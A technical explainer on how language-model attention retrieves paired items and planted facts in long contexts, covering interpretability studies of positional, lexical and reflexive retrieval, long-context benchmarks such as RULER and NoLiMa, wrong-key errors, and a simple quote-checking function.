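| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.266 | 0.879 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.22 | 0.213 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.89 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 2 | −2.00 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 2 | −3.56 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1 | −5.56 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Order alone gives the right pair about 0.27 of the weight and each neighbour 0.21. The right pair ranks first, but anything that raises a neighbour's score by more than 0.22 will put the neighbour ahead. The lexical bonus raises the right pair's weight to about 0.88 and widens its lead in score to 3.22.

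The bonus makes errors less likely without changing which errors are most likely. With or without it, 58 per cent of the weight on wrong pairs goes to the fourth and sixth pairs, and 88 per cent goes to pairs within two places of the right one. A model that combines these scores should therefore make fewer mistakes than one that uses order alone, but when it does make one, it should still tend to pick a neighbouring pair.

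The first and last pairs in the list have an advantage even if the scores are no sharper there, because they have neighbours on only one side. With the same formula and no bonus, the first pair would get 0.42 of the weight when it is correct.

Scores like these could come from tags spaced along an arc in two dimensions, because the cosine of a small angle drops below 1 roughly in proportion to the square of the angle. Ten tags spaced 11 degrees apart, with a score scale of 12, give almost the same scores as the table.

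### How well the combined model predicts the answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the probabilities that the models gave to each possible answer.

```
score of group i = w_pos × (bell curve centred on group P, evaluated at i)
                   + w_lex[L]   if i = L
                   + w_ref[R]   if i = R
```

P, L and R are the groups selected by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The fitted bell curve is wider when P is in the middle of the list than when it is near the ends. In this formula, the bell curve is the score itself and flattens out far from P, so distant groups keep a small, roughly equal share of the probability. In the ten-pair example, however, their share keeps shrinking with distance.

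The team averaged the results of 150 transplants for each combination of P, L and R in a list of 20, which gave 8,000 probability distributions. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of these and tested it on half of the rest. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical distributions.

| Version of the formula | Question asks for first member | Middle member | Last member |
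|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with exact positions | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact positions alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Replacing the bell curve with an exact position makes the result about 0.1 worse, which is good evidence that the spread across nearby positions is part of how the model retrieves items. Using exact positions alone does worse than giving every group equal probability, because it puts all the probability on one group, which is often the wrong one.

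The team's figure of 95 per cent agreement compares averages over many prompts, in which differences between particular names and objects largely cancel out. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of individual answers. The formula only adds the three terms, although the team saw that mechanisms selecting nearby groups strengthen or suppress each other. Its close fit suggests that these interactions have a fairly small effect on the averages.

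### Wrong answers that contain the right one

A model can answer with the wrong item even when its internal vector contains information about the right one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct action from the vector at the last token.

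Fourteen models made enough mistakes to analyse. When they answered wrongly, the probe still identified the right action about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight actions. When the researchers kept a list the same and asked about each of its nouns in turn, the probe gave the right action about half the time on average, though this varied widely between models. A probe that ignored the question would have been right only 12.5 per cent of the time, so the probe was detecting more than which actions appeared in the list.

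Blending is one possible explanation for these failures, though Ravulapalli and colleagues didn't trace the errors to particular heads. A head that gives 0.27 of its weight to the right item and 0.21 to each neighbour writes information about all three, and later layers may then favour a neighbour. The information the probe read was still usable, since pushing the vector towards the probe's answer in a similar task with six pairs raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points.

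### Splitting one head's scores into order and words

Researchers have to look at a single head's queries and keys to find out whether it uses both order and words. Lee and colleagues do this with contrastive covariances, which require only prompts that differ in the right way, whereas QK attribution requires a trained sparse autoencoder.

The method pairs each query with two keys, one that matches it on the feature of interest and one that doesn't, keeping other features the same on average. For each pair, it multiplies every query coordinate by every key coordinate to form a table. It then averages the tables for matches and mismatches separately over many prompts, and subtracts the mismatch average from the match average.

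Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, one for order and one for the word, and each is +1 or −1. The word coordinates are unrelated in both conditions, so their products average zero.

```
order matches:         order differs:         difference:
[ 1  0 ]               [ -1  0 ]              [ 2  0 ]
[ 0  0 ]               [  0  0 ]              [ 0  0 ]
```

Only the product of the two order coordinates remains, so the difference has rank 1. In a real head, a feature can spread over many coordinates. Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its main directions, to find the directions involved and count how many matter.

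The first test of the method used small heads trained to match two known features. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had room for both features, but not when the features had to share dimensions. Features in real heads may also share dimensions, in which case the method wouldn't separate them cleanly.

They then gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts with nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of the objects. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. In these heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity took up nine or ten.

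This difference fits the idea that order is represented less precisely than words. Nine items that are all equally far from one another fit in nine or ten dimensions but not in two or three. The number of dimensions alone doesn't prove the idea, though, because large enough scores can separate many items even in two dimensions.

To check that the heads used these dimensions, Lee and colleagues swapped the order part of the keys between the correct box and another box. This moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping the object part also moved some of it, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

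The method can also reveal mistakes that don't show in the final attention weights. In one example, the order part of a head's score favoured the wrong box, B, and the object part gave some support to another wrong box, A. Much of the score remained unexplained. The team looked only for order and object identity, so the method could not have found a reflexive pointer in these heads.

### Single heads and whole layers

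These experiments on keys show that individual heads can match by both order and words. But Lee and colleagues measured where the heads attended, not whether the model's answer changed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answers by replacing the whole vector at the last token. Many heads and MLP layers contribute to that vector, so their result doesn't show which heads use the three kinds of information. A single head might combine them, or different heads might each use one.

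Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention between chosen tokens in Gemma 2 2B. When the answer was the first member of a pair, preventing the queried word from attending to its earlier copy and the token after that copy reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer was the second member, accuracy was still 90 per cent even with attention from the queried word to all the listed items blocked. This supports the distinction between reflexive and lexical retrieval, because only the reflexive mechanism needs a pointer from the list. The block covered all the heads in the affected layers, so it doesn't identify the heads responsible either.

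Retrieval probably involves many heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research that identified 40 heads in LLaMA-7B that fetch the object from the correct box, with other heads supplying positional information for their queries. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that exchanging the attention patterns of a group of heads can redirect retrieval to a different pair. This connects attention to retrieval more directly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single head. Researchers could test whether the blur in one head leads to wrong answers by changing only the part of its keys that encodes order and checking whether the model names a neighbouring item more often.

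## Finding one key in a long document

Several open models can find a fact in a 100,000-token document when the question repeats the fact's key word. They do much worse when the question only describes the fact. They also sometimes pick the wrong fact when the document contains many facts of the same form. This mistake is hard to notice because the answer is a value in the right format, but it belongs to another key.

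### Planted facts

To test retrieval, researchers plant a fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask for it at the end. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". The model must then give the number for "long-context". Here "long-context" is a key in the database sense, the text a value is filed under, not an attention head's key vector.

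A harder test plants several facts that differ only in their keys and values. Suppose a document gives 4471902 as the code for the north gate and 8820316 as the code for the south gate, and the question is about the north gate. A model that misses the fact may answer that the document gives no code, while one that matches the wrong key answers 8820316. A reader has to go back to the text to find the second mistake, because 8820316 is also a code in the document and has the right length.

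In both tests, the question shares a word with the fact, so the model can find the fact just by matching that word. Other tests remove the shared word, so the model has to match by meaning or world knowledge.

### Many keys of the same form

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 13 tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6 per cent at the shortest length to 81.2 at the longest, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96.5 to 66.6. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about two points. The tasks also include counting words and following chains of variables, so these averages don't measure matching alone.

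The team also studied the errors of one model, Yi-34B. It retrieved a single planted number almost perfectly, but when planted facts filled the whole text, its score at 256,000 tokens fell by about 40 points. It returned values that belonged to other keys, often ones nearby in the text. It had apparently found roughly the right region but not the right key, much as models confuse neighbouring pairs in a list.

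Oskin ran the same tasks on two smaller models with ordinary attention, using 100 examples of each task. The scores in the table are percentages. A UUID is a random identifier of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f.

| What the text contains | Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One word with a number, among essays | 100 | 100 |
| One word with a UUID, among essays | 72 | 90 |
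| Several words with numbers, among essays | 93 | 87 |
| Nothing but words with numbers | 76 | 59 |
| Nothing but UUIDs paired with UUIDs | 73 | 53 |

The UUID in the second row has no competitors, so most of the errors there probably come from copying, not from finding the wrong key. Length alone wouldn't produce such a large gap between UUIDs and numbers. If a model copied each character correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would get 72 per cent of 32-character strings and 93 per cent of seven-digit numbers right, but Mistral got every number right.

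Repeats inside the string may add to the difficulty. About 85 per cent of random strings of this kind repeat some pair of adjacent characters, and matching on that pair isn't enough for a head to identify the right continuation. Nobody has traced these errors to particular heads, though Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B sometimes left a UUID incomplete in texts of more than 128,000 tokens.

Random keys don't seem to be harder to tell apart than words. If choosing the key and copying the value were independent problems, Llama's scores in the second and fourth rows would imply a score of 53 in the last row, which is what it got. Mistral's would imply 55, but it scored 73. Perhaps UUIDs resemble one another less than common words do, or perhaps Mistral copies them better when they fill the text. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*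 (2025) describes how to isolate the effect of an identifier's format by keeping the retrieval task the same and replacing only the hyphens with another symbol, such as "&".

Stronger models can find the right record among others with very similar names. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested three models on 300 records totalling about 20,000 tokens, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was close to perfect when the other records were unrelated or on the same subject. When they had the same format, it fell to 88.9 per cent for Claude, 96.7 for GPT-4.1 and about 85 for Gemma. When they had nearly the same name as the correct record, Claude scored 100 per cent and GPT-4.1 98.3.

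A shared format therefore caused more errors than a similar name, at least for Claude and GPT-4.1. The evidence is thin. Only Claude's fall was statistically significant, and its 95 per cent confidence interval was 2.8 to 22.2 points. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026. And 20,000 tokens is short for a model that accepts a million.

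A model's design can also make similar keys harder to separate. Most open models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some newer hybrid designs keep it in layers that attend to only a short window and omit it from layers that attend to the whole text.

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the transplant method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to 22 models. Order was the most common basis for retrieval in all 13 models with the usual encoding in every layer. In all nine models that varied the encoding between layers, the most common basis was either the word in the question or a pointer to the answer.

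The 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that differed only in design. Leaving out the encoding in the whole-text layers roughly halved the use of order relative to the other two mechanisms. This design was better at finding several facts at once and at answering questions, but worse at telling competing keys apart. The competing keys in their test are four words long and share up to three words. Order is one of the few remaining clues when keys are this similar, so a model that represents order poorly has less information to distinguish them.

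### Questions that share no word with the fact

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, planted facts that share almost no words with the question. For example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To find the right sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because matching the spelling of words doesn't help.

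"NoLiMa: Long-Context Evaluation Beyond Literal Matching" tested 13 models that claim to handle at least 128,000 tokens, using questions that shared few words with the fact to be found. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the models scored less than half their score on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. The models did much better at the same lengths when the question and the fact shared words, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's key word lowered scores further, as one would expect if attention favours shared words. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped but did not prevent the decline.

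Newer small models have the same weakness. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6 per cent on this test at 4,000 tokens and 4.0 per cent at 32,000. Its score on a more conventional question-answering task fell only from 85.2 to 75.4 over the same range. The paper's method adjusts the position encoding to suit the question. At 32,000 tokens, it raised the older Qwen2.5-7B from 17.2 to 29.1 per cent but Qwen3-4B only to 8.3 per cent, so position encoding can't be the whole problem.

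The other passages in the text also affect how well a model finds the correct one. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the correct passage in the NoLiMa text and varied the rest. Passages that a search system had picked as relevant to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the gap grew with the number of passages. Tests with random filler may therefore underestimate how hard it is to find a passage in a document about a single subject.

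Oskin measured how matching by description changes with distance. Each document contained a seven-digit code filed under a key word, and three competing codes in the same form. The question either repeated the key word or described what it names without using any of its content words. The table gives the percentage of codes the models returned correctly, usually out of about 81.

| Question and distance to the fact | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
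|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95 | 89 | 99 |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63 | 44 | 84 |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | not given | 17 | 75 |
| Description, 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 7–11 | 9–16 | 0 |
| Exact word, same long distances | 89 | 94 | 94 |

A question about "the pet" can be answered from a passage about "the cat" if the passage is nearby. At long distances, the question has to use the word "cat" for the passage to be found. The larger model keeps matching by description over longer distances, but it also fails at 128,000 tokens.

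This is a single-author preprint on three older open models, and some of its comparisons change two things at once. For Llama-3.1-8B, both the distance and the background text changed between 20,000 and 128,000 tokens. The background text stayed the same for the 70B model, so its fall from 75 per cent to zero is better evidence of the effect of distance. GPT-4o's 69.7 per cent on NoLiMa suggests that not all models fail completely at 32,000 tokens, though that test uses different questions and does not add three competing codes.

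The cause is unclear. In the earlier arithmetic, a similar token loses its attention weight sooner than an identical one as the text grows, which would produce this kind of gap. But crowding can't fully explain it. When Oskin also moved the passage's keys much closer to the question and left fewer other passages in view, Mistral found the code by its exact word in 24 of 25 documents, up from 20, but still found it by description in only one.

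The position encoding helps explain why exact matches survive over long distances. In Mistral-7B, each head has 64 pairs of coordinates that rotate with position. The fastest pair makes a full turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million. Between a query and a distant key, the fast pairs have turned so far that their agreement is practically random, but the slow ones have hardly moved. In one document, the 15 slowest pairs contributed 59 per cent of the score between queries and distant keys, compared with the 23 per cent expected if all pairs contributed equally. The head can therefore match the word with little information about its exact position.

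### When the passage has to be visible

In Oskin's three-key test, the document contains three codes in the same form, and the question gives the key for one of them. With ordinary attention at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B found the code in all 100 documents when only one was planted, but found the right code in 87 when there were three. Mistral-7B scored 99 with one code and 93 with three at 32,000 tokens.

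To find out when the model makes the match, Oskin hid the correct passage from it until a chosen point in the question or answer. The experiment used either no competing codes or three.

| Correct passage becomes visible | No competing codes | Three competing codes |
|---|---|---|
| At the key word in the question | 16 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| After the key word, four tokens before the first digit | 15 of 16 | 4 of 8 |
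| At the position that predicts the first digit | 8 of 16 | 2 of 8 |

Guessing among four codes would give two out of eight on average. In a larger test with 81 documents and three competitors, the model found the code 75 times when the passage became visible just before the key word, and never when it became visible just after.

This is probably because a transformer computes the vectors at each position once, from left to right. When it processes "north gate" in the question, heads can match the words with their earlier copy and write information about that passage into the current position. Later positions can then use this information to find the code. If the passage is hidden while the model processes "north gate", the stored vectors lack this information, and revealing the passage later doesn't change them. The last position can still match text of the form "the code for … is", but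 all the competing facts have that form too.

This fits the account in which retrieval works through pointers, though Oskin didn't identify the heads involved. The effect of recomputing the question with the passage visible supports this account. In one version of the test, where the passage arrived only after the model had named the thing in question, recomputing raised the number of correct answers from 1 out of 81 to all 81.

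The role of competition is less certain. In the table, a single code is usually still readable when it appears late. But in the larger version, Mistral failed on all 28 documents without competitors when the passage appeared after the key word. The timing was therefore strict in both setups with competitors, and in the larger one even without them.

Retrieval also depends on the attention sink. In Mistral-7B, sinks received about 60 per cent of all attention weight in windows of 2,048 tokens. If a head can no longer match its sink, softmax moves that weight to ordinary tokens, and the head adds noise where it would otherwise have added almost nothing.

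Oskin's software stored distant text outside the model and kept the sink at a usable position by repeatedly rotating its key, which let rounding error build up. After about 8,100 rotations, in a document of a million tokens, the key had a cosine similarity of only 0.43 with its correct value. Mistral found none of 16 planted codes, even though the relevant passages were visible. It found 12 when the sink's key was kept exact and nothing else changed. Llama-3.1-8B found all 16 without this correction, so models differ in how much they depend on an exact sink.

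### Does softmax make long retrieval impossible?

Veličković and colleagues argue, with a proof, that no softmax head can stay sharp as the number of items grows. They also trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. The training sets had at most 16 items. The table gives the network's accuracy on larger sets, averaged over ten training runs, with and without a correction that sharpens the softmax when attention is too spread out.

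| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Finding the largest item differs somewhat from finding a key. The top items in a larger random set lie closer together and are harder to compare, but a document can grow without its keys becoming more alike. Even so, Mohsenvand's result with a hard count shows that a network's comparisons can remain sound at 4,096 items when soft counting fails, so the spread of attention is itself a source of error.

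The proof concerns the limit of very long texts and doesn't give a practical length at which retrieval must fail. It is therefore compatible with Llama-3.1-8B's perfect score on single codes at 128,000 tokens.

The proof also assumes that a head attends to the whole text. Oskin's system avoids this by showing the model about 25,000 tokens at a time, however long the document is. It keeps the most recent text, looks up rare words from the question in an index, and retrieves the sentences that contain them before the model processes the question. At a million tokens, both small models found all 100 single codes, and in the three-key test they found 99 and 100.

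Sharpening is harder to apply to a full language model. Veličković and colleagues couldn't simply add their correction to Gemma 2B, because a number in its input often spans several tokens and a head that focuses on just one would miss the rest. Most long identifiers would pose the same problem. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B with the correction in place, it improved on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

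### Searching, quoting and checking

If the key is a specific string, such as an invoice number or a function name, an ordinary program can search for it. The program finds every exact occurrence and reports when there is none. The model can then work with a short passage instead of the full document. The search doesn't help if the question only describes the key, or if the document has "No. 4417" and the program searches for "invoice 4417".

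The search also has to use the part of the text that distinguishes one fact from another. *Oilbird* (2026) gives an example from software that speeds up a model by copying likely continuations from earlier text. A request for a colleague's travel status begins with the same words as an earlier request about John. Those words are common to all such requests and don't include the name, so an exact match on them copies John's details into the new request. The main model in that system checks the copied text before accepting it, but a program that returned the match directly would give the wrong person's data.

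Oskin's index has a related weakness, because it fills leftover space in the model's context with recent text, which can contain competing keys. On the RULER task that consists only of UUIDs, Mistral-7B scored 53 per cent with the index and 73 per cent with ordinary attention. Selecting passages can still help overall. *UNREAL* found that a model did better on LOFT, a set of long-document tasks, with selected passages than with the full text, at every selection size tested.

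When a question only describes the key, the model answers correctly more often if it names the key before giving the value. When Oskin asked for the name first, Mistral-7B's correct answers at 32,000 tokens rose from 9 to 56 out of 81, and Llama-3.1-8B's at 128,000 tokens rose from 13 to 61. Once the model has written the key, such as "cat", that word is near the end of the text, and heads can match it exactly to the same word in the distant passage.

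The name has to be right, and Mistral produced the right name in only 58 of the 81 cases. Longer reasoning was not a substitute, since a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason at length named the right thing in 66 cases but returned the right code in only 43.

Quoting the source sentence also gives the reader something to check. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to test this by requiring models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. One version adds a sentence that contradicts common knowledge, so an answer from memory differs from one based on the document.

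A program can check such a quotation without another model:

```python
def supported(document, quote, key, value):
    return quote in document and key in quote and value in quote
```

All three conditions are necessary. A check that only looked for the value in the document would accept 8820316 as the code for the north gate, because the document contains that number. If the model quotes the sentence about the south gate, the quotation fails the test for "north gate", and if it changes "south" to "north", the quotation no longer occurs in the document.

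The check can still pass a wrong answer. The string "invoice 441" also occurs inside "invoice 4417", so the program should compare whole identifiers. If the quoted sentence gives the codes for both gates, an answer with either code would pass. The document may also contain an old and a new code for the same gate, and a quotation of either would pass unless the program also looks for every other occurrence of the key.
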